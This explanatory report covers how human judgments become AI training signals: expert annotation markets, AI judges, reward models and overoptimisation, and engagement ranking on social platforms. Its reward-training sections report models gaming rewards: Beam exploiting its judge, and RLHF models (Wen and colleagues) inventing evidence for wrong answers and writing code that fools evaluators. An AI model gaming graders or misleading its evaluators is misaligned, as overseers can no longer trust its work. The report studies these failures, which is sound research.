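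The model judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but they ranked the other systems differently. Comparing four systems on five measures gives 30 pairs to put in order. The reported correlations imply that Gemini ordered 22 of these pairs as the physicians did, Claude 19 and GPT-5.5 only 12. Random guessing would match about 15. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. The three judges combined matched only about 14 pairs.

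The disagreement is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest. The physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally for accuracy, so a judge that reversed those two made no serious mistake. The physicians also agreed only moderately with each other, with kappas from 0.23 to 0.38 on four measures and 0.09 on how easy an answer was to verify. But GPT-5.5's preference for its own answers is a systematic error.

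The specialists may have had biases of their own. They took a median of about two minutes to submit their ratings, which left little time to check sources. Every system beat its rivals on accuracy when its answer was longer, and GPT-5.5, which came last, gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. Longer answers may contain more useful detail, but length alone doesn't make them more accurate. OpenEvidence also supplied the questions and sent out the surveys, and about half of the graders had accounts with it. It still ranked first among physicians without accounts and on questions from HealthBench, but its lead was smaller in both cases.

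The results from PRBench and the clinical study may differ because the models had different tasks. In PRBench, experts had already decided what a good answer must contain, and the models only had to check for it. In the clinical study, the models also had to decide what mattered, and they matched the specialists much less closely. This suggests that a developer can save money by using experts to set the standards and models to apply them. The comparison is tentative because the studies used different models, subjects and measures of agreement. Rubrics may also lose information. Feng and colleagues cite research in which rubrics were less accurate than direct comparisons, particularly in expert fields.

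### The market for specialist work

The companies that supply annotation have moved from selling large volumes of simple labels to finding people with credentials. Scale AI, founded in 2016, had revenue of $870 million in 2024, according to Contrary Research. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI then ended their contracts with Scale, since a competitor now owned part of it. In 2025, xAI also cut the number of general annotators, or "tutors", that it employed.

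Much of Scale's business went to Surge and Mercor. Surge, founded in 2020, had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024 and says it has never taken outside investment. Mercor began as a hiring platform in 2023 and turned to supplying experts for AI training after Meta's deal. Investors valued it at $10 billion in October 2025, and by July 2026 it was in talks at $20 billion. Its gross revenue had reached an annual rate of $2 billion, although such companies' gross revenue normally includes what they pay contractors. One market report puts the entire data-labelling industry at $2.6 billion in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

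Specialist work pays much better than the tasks that cost a cent or two each. In August 2026, Data Annotation, the subsidiary that hires Surge's workers, advertised $25 to $50 an hour for general work and $75 to $150 for engineers, lawyers, doctors and finance specialists. Contrary Research says most competitors use workers in poorer countries at about $5 an hour. It also says Surge charges clients 1.5 to 10 times what its competitors do, so the client's extra cost may be much larger than the difference in wages.

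Higher pay hasn't ended disputes over working conditions. Surge treats its workers as contractors, so they have no paid leave or guaranteed hours. A lawsuit in May 2025 alleged that they were really employees, and the workers' lawyers accused the company of "wage theft on a massive scale".

Expert annotation has also become a data security risk. Contrary Research reports that a breach at Mercor in March 2026 briefly drove AI companies to its competitors. A supplier that works for several AI developers may hold prompts, rubrics and test problems that reveal what each developer is trying to teach its model. Splitting the work among suppliers limits the damage from one breach but gives more companies access to this material.

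*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-week study of a university team building a chatbot to advise teachers. The teaching experts grew tired of repetitive tasks, and some found it hard to write evaluation criteria because they knew little about how AI systems work. They also worried about handing over their professional knowledge as training data. When they couldn't supply enough examples, the team used data augmentation. This was one small project, but a commercial developer could easily face the same problems with busy doctors or lawyers.

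### Whether the extra money is well spent

None of these studies compares the same model trained on expert labels and on cheaper labels bought for the same total price, which is the comparison a developer most needs. GPQA shows that experts know more, and PRBench shows that they can write detailed tests, but neither shows that a model learns more from $100,000 of expert work than from $100,000 of general work. Public evidence on this question is thin, and Surge's sales are a poor substitute because buyers may be paying for reputation or speed.

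In Snow and colleagues' experiment on news headlines, models trained on cheap ratings mostly did better than models trained on one expert's ratings. This was fairly close to a fair comparison of cheap and expert labels, but the researchers did not match the two sets by cost. Anyone can also judge whether a headline is sad, so we can learn little from the result about subjects that need expertise, such as tax law.

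The formula for random labelling errors gives a rough estimate of what an expert label is worth. If experts get 10% of yes-or-no labels wrong and general annotators get 30% wrong, one expert label is worth four general ones. At the hourly rates that Data Annotation advertises, specialists cost about three times as much, so they would be slightly better value if both groups worked at the same speed. If general annotators get only 20% wrong, an expert label is worth 1.8 general ones, and the general annotators are better value. Neither calculation applies to mistakes that the general annotators share, such as those caused by a common false belief about a drug.

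A developer can test whether expert labels are worth the price before signing a large contract. It can spend equal amounts on expert and general labels for the same kind of task, fine-tune a copy of one model on each set, and have other experts grade the answers without knowing which copy produced them. A third copy, trained on general labels with experts reviewing only the disputed items, would show whether a small amount of expert time is enough. The graders should check the answers against sources, and the developer should compare answers of similar length, since even specialists seem to favour longer ones.

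## How judgments become a training reward

Reflection's main reward-training run for Beam produced more than 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks. At ten seconds per attempt, people would have needed about 280,000 hours to grade them all. Developers therefore build human judgment into an automatic scorer, such as a reward model or a set of tests, which grades the attempts. Any mistakes in that judgment carry over into the scorer, and the model learns to write answers that score higher because of them.

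### From comparisons to rewards

A reward model usually starts as a language model, which the developer alters so that it outputs a single number for each answer. Annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects their choices to the numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of answers A and B. If they are equal, an annotator should prefer A half the time. If r_A is higher by 1, this rises to 73%, and if it is higher by 2.2, to 90%. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the rewards, so adding five points to every reward would not change them. Training adjusts the reward model to raise the probability of the choices annotators made.

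The developer can then train the chatbot on these scores, which is called reinforcement learning. Another option is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the chatbot unchanged. The chatbot writes n answers, and the software keeps the one with the highest score.

### Errors in the comparisons

Suppose 90% of careful judges would prefer answer A to answer B, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 2.2. If random mistakes flip a quarter of the labels, A wins 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the recorded comparisons, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.85. The smaller gap still favours A, so training pushes the chatbot towards answers like A.

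Random labelling errors do shrink the difference in reward between bad answers and terrible ones. If B recommends a fatal dose and 99% of careful judges prefer A, the reward gap between A and B should be 4.6. With a quarter of the labels flipped, it is only 1.07, barely more than 0.85. Training a chatbot on these rewards does too little to discourage the fatal mistake if avoiding it makes the style slightly worse. More labels won't restore the difference unless the developer also estimates the error rate and corrects for it.

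A shared bias can reverse the gap. Suppose A is the shorter answer, and half the labels come from people who pick the longer one without reading either. A now wins only 45% of comparisons, and the gap becomes −0.2. The reward model learns to favour length over quality, and a chatbot can easily make its answers longer.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Even a fairly good reward model becomes a poor guide if a developer optimises against it for long enough. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a chatbot's answers against a smaller model and checked the results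 with the gold model.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's score continued to improve. For best-of-n sampling, the results fitted

R = d × (α − β × d)

R is the gain in gold score, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The distance d measures how far the answers have moved from the chatbot's original behaviour. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

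Ordinary random error can't explain the fall. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, then a higher score always means higher expected quality. If the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of any gain in score is real on average. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has an unusual distribution or the fall has another cause. A likely cause is systematic error, where the smaller model overrates some kind of answer and optimisation then favours answers of that kind.

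More comparisons raised the gold scores and reduced the decline, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons did no better than one, although repeating data works well in pretraining. A single pass over four times as many comparisons did much better. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the study found no explicit law for the number of comparisons, so developers can't use it to work out how many to buy.

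The experiment may understate the problem, because the gold model's labels always matched its scores, while human annotators make mistakes. Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits chatbots trained directly on comparisons, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. Smaller models relied more on length, and a correction for length didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse.

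Reflection had a problem with over-optimisation while training Beam for conversation. A language model judged each of Beam's answers against a fixed answer from another model. In the first version, quality peaked early and then collapsed as Beam learned to exploit the judge. Later versions used stronger judges and better answers for comparison, and penalised length and unnecessary follow-up questions.

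Every two weeks, Reflection also collected new human labels on the latest model's answers, because old labels don't cover faults that the model has only just developed. People cared most about whether an answer covered everything when they judged early versions of Beam, but cared more about whether it stayed focused in later versions. A separate AI judge, which Reflection regularly adjusted to match these labels, predicted that people would prefer the finished model to GLM-5.2, a rival open-weight model, 56.5% of the time. Human raters preferred it 56.3% of the time in a test.

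### More comparisons or better ones

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Skywork AI, is the largest public test of quality and scale together. The researchers gathered 40 million comparisons from public datasets and kept 26 million, which they used to train reward models with up to 8 billion parameters.

In the first stage, people checked labels under strict rules. They had to use a search engine to check factual claims and an AI model to run any code, but they made the final judgment themselves. The researchers trained a reward model on labels from language models, tested it against the human labels, and searched for new pairs similar to those it had got wrong. Language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-checked examples in the prompt. Eight rounds of this process produced about a million pairs.

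The second stage covered tens of millions of pairs and involved no people. For a pair to pass, its existing label had to agree with a reward model trained only on human-checked data. The label also had to agree with either the best reward model from the first stage or a group of language models.

The researchers tested whether this checking helped, using an early version with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on their initial reward model. With checked pairs, scores rose steadily as the data grew. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on only about 290,000 of the checked pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

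If the errors in the unchecked pairs were random, the additional data should have helped, because 12 million labels with 30% flipped are still worth nearly 2 million clean ones under the formula for random labelling errors. The unchecked labels probably repeated the same mistakes, or the pairs added little that was new. None of the pairs set aside for the second stage in the finished dataset originally had human labels, so this is better evidence against unchecked machine labels than against cheap human ones.

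Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels on discarded pairs and added them to the training data. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing the labels should help only if most were wrong, so the filter had evidently found bad labels as well as difficult pairs.

Another experiment varied what the human annotators had to work with:

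| Information and tools | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new annotation | 71.0 |
| The conversation and both answers | 71.4 |
| Also AI-written notes and guidelines for each pair | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and the full rules | 74.2 |

Each group of annotators labelled a different set of pairs, and these sets had given results up to 0.6 points apart before the experiment, so the gain of 0.4 points from only reading the answers could be chance. The largest gain came when annotators had the tools to check what they read. In a related test, having language models filter the pairs without human examples raised the score by only 0.1 points.

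These benchmarks measure how often a reward model picks the better of the answers it is given. A high score doesn't guarantee that the reward model will stay reliable when a chatbot is trained to maximise its scores. Liu and colleagues found that gains on RewardBench, the best-known of these benchmarks, often didn't carry over to other benchmarks.

### Convincing wrong answers

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model gave over-optimised answers lower scores, but human evaluators may not notice anything wrong with them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 billion parameters using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means training on rewards derived from people's judgments. They then paid people to judge whether the models' answers were correct.

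In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers rewarded one version of the model based on judgments people had made without a time limit, and another based on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, imitating how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

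The evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. The table shows how training changed their approval of the answers and how often they misjudged them.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
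| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The answers were hardly more correct than before. When the reward came from untimed judgments, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and their overall accuracy was worse than chance. The reading models had learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers. The programs had become harder to read, and incorrect ones more often passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote.

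The researchers had not rewarded deception. They attribute this result to similar weaknesses in the reward and the evaluators, so that answers that exploited the reward also fooled the evaluators. The programming result is less surprising than the others because the model was explicitly rewarded for passing two easy tests. Evaluators with more time might also have caught more of the errors. But developers often rely on quick ratings to decide whether training has worked, and Wen and colleagues show that such ratings can improve when the answers haven't. Ratings from a chatbot's users could mislead developers in the same way.

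### Tests and rubrics as graders

For programs and mathematics, developers can often use an automatic test instead of a reward model. A confident tone won't help a wrong answer pass, but any flaw in the test becomes part of the reward. If a test checks only eight of a program's ten requirements, a program that meets those eight and ignores the other two earns full reward. If the developer also penalises long responses, as Reflection does, the incomplete program may score higher than a complete one.

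Reflection started with several million tasks for reinforcement learning and kept nearly a million. It defined a high-quality task as one with "zero noise" in its reward, meaning that only a real solution earns the reward and the same answer always gets the same score. For command-line tasks, the reference solution had to earn full reward in five out of five attempts, and doing nothing had to earn no reward in five out of five. An AI agent then tried to earn full reward with a wrong or incomplete solution, and Reflection removed every task where the agent succeeded.

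For software tasks, one AI judge looked for tests that would reject a reasonable solution, and another for tests that would accept an incomplete one. In mathematics and science, Reflection removed questions with easily guessed answers, since rewarding a lucky guess can teach a model to guess. It also removed questions on which a strong model did worse than a weak one, because the official answer was probably wrong. The tasks also had to be neither too easy nor too hard. Training compares several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if they all succeed or all fail.

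Loopholes are worth finding early because an exploit can spread quickly once it becomes common. Reflection describes the spread of a behaviour with a formula from population genetics, in which the log-odds of the behaviour change at a rate proportional to

g × π × (1 − π)

Here π is the share of answers that show the behaviour, and g is how much more reward those answers earn than the others. The log-odds rise about 25 times faster when half the answers contain the exploit than when 1% do. An exploit may therefore look harmless for much of a training run and then spread to most answers. A related formula predicted the gains in reward across 318 of Reflection's runs fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79.

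Business reports and presentations have no simple tests, so a language model grades them against a rubric. To find loopholes in the rubric, Reflection had one judge apply it and another decide whether the work achieved its purpose. If the two disagreed, the rubric might be rewarding the wrong thing.

The reward also determines whether a model admits ignorance. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Reflection gave 0.5 for declining to answer, so answering has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 50%. An earlier version also distinguished confident answers from hedged ones, but the judge relied on wording to gauge confidence, and Beam learned to exploit this.

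Using several AI judges may not correct their errors. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' judgments with people's on answers in eight Indian languages. On two subjective criteria, the models agreed with one another about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% as high as people's agreement with each other. On a criterion with checkable requirements, it was 88% as high. Averaging several models' scores brought the result closer to the models' shared view than to people's. The gap may differ in English.

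Learning to exploit a grader may also change a model's behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models that learned to do this also misbehaved in other ways. The finding resembles emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on insecure code made a model behave maliciously on unrelated subjects. If Anthropic's finding holds generally, a loophole in a coding test is a safety problem as well as a waste of compute.

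### Whose judgment the labels represent

The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't distinguish mistakes from real disagreement. If answer A beats answer B in 70% of comparisons, the reward gap between them is 0.85, whether careless annotators flipped a quarter of the labels or 30% of people sincerely prefer B. How the developer should treat the 30% depends on whose judgment the labels are supposed to represent.

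Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators can have:

| Role | What annotators do | Whom to choose | Suitable question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Judge as the developer would | People who agree with the developer | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? |
| Evidence | Provide evidence about facts or a community's views | Experts, or a representative sample | Is this dose correct? Is this word offensive? |
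| Authority | Decide on the public's behalf | A random, representative group | Should the chatbot take a position on a political controversy? |

OpenAI's work on InstructGPT mostly fits the extension role. The researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they chose annotators partly for agreeing with them. In a 2022 study, Anthropic let its annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't screen them for agreement with the researchers. Coyne classifies this approach as evidence.

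Problems arise when a developer mixes incompatible annotator roles. Removing annotators who disagree with the company makes sense if their job is to apply its preferred tone, but it defeats the purpose of a panel meant to represent the public. Instructions can also leave the annotators' role unclear. OpenAI asked annotators to make sure answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, without saying whether to apply the company's standards, the community's or their own. Coyne suggests such instructions may partly explain why annotators often disagree.

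He recommends dividing annotation into separate qualities, such as accuracy and tone, and choosing and checking annotators differently for each. This would cost more, and he acknowledges that someone would still have to decide how much each quality counts.

Authority is probably the hardest role to put into practice, because the company still writes the questions and pays the panel. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and let them make decisions. But a company can usually ignore or dissolve a panel whose decisions it dislikes, unless it has bound itself not to.

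Small technical details can hide these choices. For Beam's conversational training, five annotators compared each pair of answers, and Reflection averaged the ratings of the three who agreed most. This is sensible if the other two were careless, but if two in five people really dislike an answer's tone, it may leave their view out of the reward model's training data.

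## How recommender systems optimise for engagement

A social network can learn from its users' likes, replies and other actions, known as engagement, whereas chatbot developers pay annotators to judge answers. Most large platforms rank their feeds by predicted engagement. The feed of X (formerly Twitter) is unusually easy to examine because the company has published much of its code.

### How a feed is built

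*A Like Is Worth 0.5* follows a request through the code that X released in August 2026. Its writer used AI to read the code, so some details may be wrong. When a user opens the app, the software first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. A retrieval model picks others based on what the user has engaged with before. X said that in an older version of the feed, about half came from followed accounts.

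A ranking model then makes about sixty predictions for each candidate, such as the chance that this user will like it, reply to it, follow its author or report it. The software multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds the results. It then adjusts the scores. For example, an author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score, and posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. The software selects 50 posts so that enough remain after a final check for unsuitable content, then shows 35.

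The user's response to each post becomes a new training example, labelled yes or no for each possible action. Engineers retrain the model on these examples so that when it predicts a 4% chance of a reply, users reply about 4% of the time.

Users provide more of these labels than any annotation company could. A platform with 100 million daily users who each see 25 posts gets 2.5 billion examples a day. At the eighth of a cent per label that Snow and colleagues paid in 2008, buying just one label per example would cost about $3 million a day.

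These labels are also almost always correct, in that the user really did reply. Their weak point is fidelity, because they don't record whether the user was glad to see the post. A reply that thanks the author gets the same label as one that insults him.

### What the weights decide

To turn its predictions into a ranking, a platform has to decide how much weight to give each action. Twitter released its ranking code in March 2023 and published the weights separately. A like had a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1.0 and a reply 13.5, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster* (2026).

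Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. Counting only these two actions, the photo scores

0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.185

A provocative remark about politics has a 2% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, so it scores

0.02 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 13.5 = 0.55

The remark ranks higher than the photo, although the user is five times as likely to like the photo. The two posts would tie if a reply had a weight of about 1.3. The company can estimate from its logs how likely a reply is, but not whether a reply is worth 1.3, 13.5 or nothing. It can test which weights make people return more often, but choosing weights this way means using return visits as the measure of value.

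In *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, New York University's CSMaP quotes a reading of the formula in which a reply was worth 27 retweets rather than 13.5. Twitter changed the weights soon after publishing them, which may explain the difference.

Later releases were less informative at first. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examined a version of the older code in which all 30 weights had a default value of zero, so readers could see which actions might count but not how much. In January 2026, X published the code for a new system built around a model derived from Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI. Researchers complained that this code didn't give them the transparency they needed, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

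X finally included working weights in August. According to Kumari in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, X still withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying spammers could exploit them. The table compares some of the August weights, as listed by Social Media Today, with those from 2023. The 2023 weight for reports comes from helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*.

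| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1.0 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Report | about −369 | −234 |

Copying a post's link now has a weight of 20, following the author 4, blocking −31 and muting −59. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that the lower weight for replies rises to 20 for original posts by the user's mutual followers.

With the weight of 5, the photo scores 0.10 and the political remark 0.21, so the remark still ranks first. But if the model predicts a 1 in 2,000 chance that the user will report the remark, the remark's score drops by 0.117 and it ranks below the photo. A small predicted chance of strong dislike can outweigh a much larger chance of a reply.

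The formula multiplies each weight by the predicted chance that a particular user will take that action. It doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that some people therefore misread the weights when they divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. The weights are also larger for rare actions, which would otherwise have almost no effect on the score.

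Which actions a ranking formula counts matters as well as how it weights them. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan welcomed the apparent absence of passive signals, such as pausing on a post, from the 2023 formula. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* (Knight First Amendment Institute), he argued that such signals reward trashy content that people can't help staring at. But *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) lists lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes among the behaviours that Twitter predicted. The August 2026 code gives each predicted second of viewing a weight of 0.004. Taken at face value, 25 predicted seconds would add twice as much to a post's score as a 10% chance of a like.

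### From clicks to watch time

Platforms have changed their targets after seeing which content the old ones favoured. YouTube's early recommendations favoured videos that attracted clicks, which a video could do with a misleading title or picture. In 2012, YouTube began to favour watch time instead.

Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin described a later version of this approach in 2016. Their model learned from which videos people clicked and which they ignored, and weighted each click by how long the person then watched. Its output approximated the expected watch time each time YouTube showed a video. If 20% of people click on a misleading video and leave after 30 seconds, it averages 6 seconds of watch time per showing. A video that 5% click on and watch for six minutes averages 18 seconds, so it ranks higher.

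Watch time is harder to gain through deception, but it favours longer videos. A ten-minute video that viewers abandon halfway counts as five minutes of watch time per view, while a one-minute video that fully answers their question counts as one.

### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. It wanted people to talk to one another more and to watch fewer videos passively. In 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported from internal documents that the new formula scored a like at one point, a reaction emoji or a plain reshare at five, and a significant comment at 30. Facebook adjusted these points according to how closely the people were connected.

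A long argument between relatives could therefore earn far more points than a photo they all liked. The documents show that Facebook's researchers warned of unhealthy effects on political and news content, and found that misinformation and violent content were especially common among reshared posts. Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades.

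Both claims can be true, because a formula can favour angry posts without causing the underlying anger. The documents are good evidence of what Facebook's researchers believed, but weaker evidence of the total effect on users, because journalists saw only what a former employee had copied.

The Washington Post reported that Facebook had for a time counted an angry emoji as five likes, then reduced its weight in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. According to Facebook's internal documents, users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before.

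### When people use more than they want

Engagement can be a poor measure of value even without anger or misleading titles. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a platform that wants to make its users happy but fails. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest hoped the host would take the bowl away.

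The model divides a user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead, and the model treats System 2's preferences as what the user really wants. System 2 decides whether to open the app, but whenever an item appeals to System 1, the user automatically moves on to the next one.

Four numbers describe a session. The average value of an item to system 2 is v, and W is the value of what the user could do elsewhere in the same time. After each item, system 2 remains interested with probability q. System 1 wants another item with probability p, which the researchers call the content's "moreishness". If the user opens the app, the expected number of items in the session is

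T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and its expected net value to system 2 is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items viewed while system 2 is still interested. The second covers those viewed afterwards, when only system 1 keeps the session going. These extra items take up more of the user's time but give system 2 nothing. If S would be negative, the user doesn't open the app.

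Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, and the platform makes its content steadily more moreish:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

Sessions grow by 40% as p rises from 0 to 0.8, while their net value falls by 80%. Sessions are longest at 15 items, where their net value reaches zero. If the content becomes slightly more moreish, the user quits altogether. A platform that tracked only session length would see steady improvement, then a sudden loss of users.

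A platform can't tell from session length alone which kind of content it has. If p stays at zero and better content holds system 2's interest for 14 items on average, the session also lasts 14 items, but its net value is 7 instead of 1.

Engagement tracks welfare fairly well when no content is very moreish and all content has roughly equal value per item. Longer sessions then mostly reflect people's continued deliberate (system 2) interest. Equal value matters because content can hold people's attention without appealing to impulse. For example, someone who wants to fix a tap may sit through a long series of videos when one short video would have been enough.

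Removing everything moreish would also be a mistake if the same qualities make content enjoyable. Suppose that in the example above, v rises from 1.5 towards 2.5 as p rises from 0 towards 1. The net value of a session then peaks at about 9.7, when the session lasts about 12 items, compared with 5 for content with no moreishness. Maximising engagement would still make sessions too long, because the longest last about 24 items and have no net value.

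The model explains how well-intentioned optimisation can go wrong, but it doesn't show what share of online content resembles potato chips. It also assumes that users can estimate the value of a visit and stay away when it is negative. People who misjudge this could keep returning to a feed that makes them worse off, so its conclusions may be too optimistic in that respect. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately leave out profit, which gives a real platform another reason to prefer long sessions.

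### Feedback loops

A ranking system learns only from the posts it shows, so it can preserve its own mistakes. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking posts from either of two cooking accounts, but limited early data lead the model to estimate 12% for one account and 8% for the other. The feed shows the first account, and more data bring its estimate down to 10%. That is still higher than 8%, so the feed may never show the second account again. More users and clicks won't correct the error if the system never collects more data on the second account.

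The usual remedy is to show some posts that the model doesn't favour. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a rule in X's code that can lift one little-seen post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to about fifteenth place in the feed. Showing such posts may reduce engagement in the short term, but it produces data that the ordinary ranking would miss.

The feed also influences the behaviour it learns from. The version X published in January 2026 based recommendations on the last 128 posts a user had engaged with, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*. If a user replies to 20 political posts during a bad week, those posts make up about 16% of that history. The feed may then show her more political posts, and she may reply to more of them. From the logs alone, it is hard to tell whether she has become more interested in politics or simply sees more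 posts that provoke her.

This loop makes the effect of any one weight hard to predict. In 2023, Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan warns that this didn't mean two to four times the audience, because a post's reach depends on how users respond and how the system responds in turn. The real effect could be smaller or larger, and only the company could measure it.

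People who write posts also adapt to the ranking. The Wall Street Journal reported that a Polish political party told Facebook its posts had gone from about half positive and half negative to 80% negative after the 2018 change. This was the party's own estimate, and politicians have a reason to blame an algorithm for their tone. But writers can respond to the ranking weights without seeing them, by repeating whatever gets a large audience.

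Publishing a recommender's weights makes its signals easier to game. About a week after X's August release, Social Media Today told readers that the best way to increase their reach was to get people to copy and share links to their posts. A copied link may have been a good sign of a useful post when nobody was trying to earn one, but it becomes a worse sign once brands write posts to get their links copied.

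This resembles the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues found with reward models, where a chatbot's score kept rising after its quality had begun to fall. On a social network, both the training procedure and millions of people with something to sell or promote search for weaknesses in the score. A platform that changes its weights often may stay ahead of these people for a while, but its older logs then record behaviour under different incentives.

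### The case for using behaviour

Despite these problems, platforms have good reasons to rely on behaviour. In surveys, people often describe the tastes they would like to have. Someone may say he wants more foreign news, then skip every article about it and read three about football. He gave up time to read those three articles, whereas answering the survey took almost no effort. A platform that relied on his answer might fill his feed with articles he never reads.

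Users' behaviour and their survey answers may also agree. Twitter's engineers wrote on the TensorFlow blog (2019) that their metrics and user surveys both showed greater satisfaction when the best tweets came first. That is the company's own account, and outside researchers have since tested similar claims with less favourable results. Still, ranking by engagement can easily be better than an arbitrary order, even if it is far from what users would choose on reflection.

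The strongest practical argument for optimising for engagement is that no other signal covers so many posts and users. A feed has to rank posts that are only minutes old for users with very different interests. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than engagement. They also point out that changing who controls the ranking wouldn't solve the problem, because even an independent browser plug-in that reordered the feed purely for the user's benefit would have to infer what the user wanted from the same clicks and viewing times.

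A signal can be essential for predicting what people will do and still be a poor measure of what is good for them. A platform can check for this while still using behavioural data. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying a sample of users after their sessions and comparing their satisfaction with how long they stayed. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too hard to stop consuming. Ten thousand answers would be far too few to rank billions of posts, but they could be enough to show that a change made sessions longer but worse.

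## What experiments show about engagement ranking

Outside researchers have tested engagement ranking, mostly with browser extensions that record or rearrange volunteers' feeds. They have learned a good deal about which posts the ranking favours, but much less about whether those posts have lasting effects on people's opinions or wellbeing.

### How users rate the selected posts

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said what emotions the writer expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged hostility and said whether the tweet had changed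 how they felt about each political side.

The table shows how the engagement selection differed from the chronological one. Differences are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the answers varied among chronological tweets.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility to political opponents | +0.24 SD |
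| Reader's anger | +0.27 SD |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 SD |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

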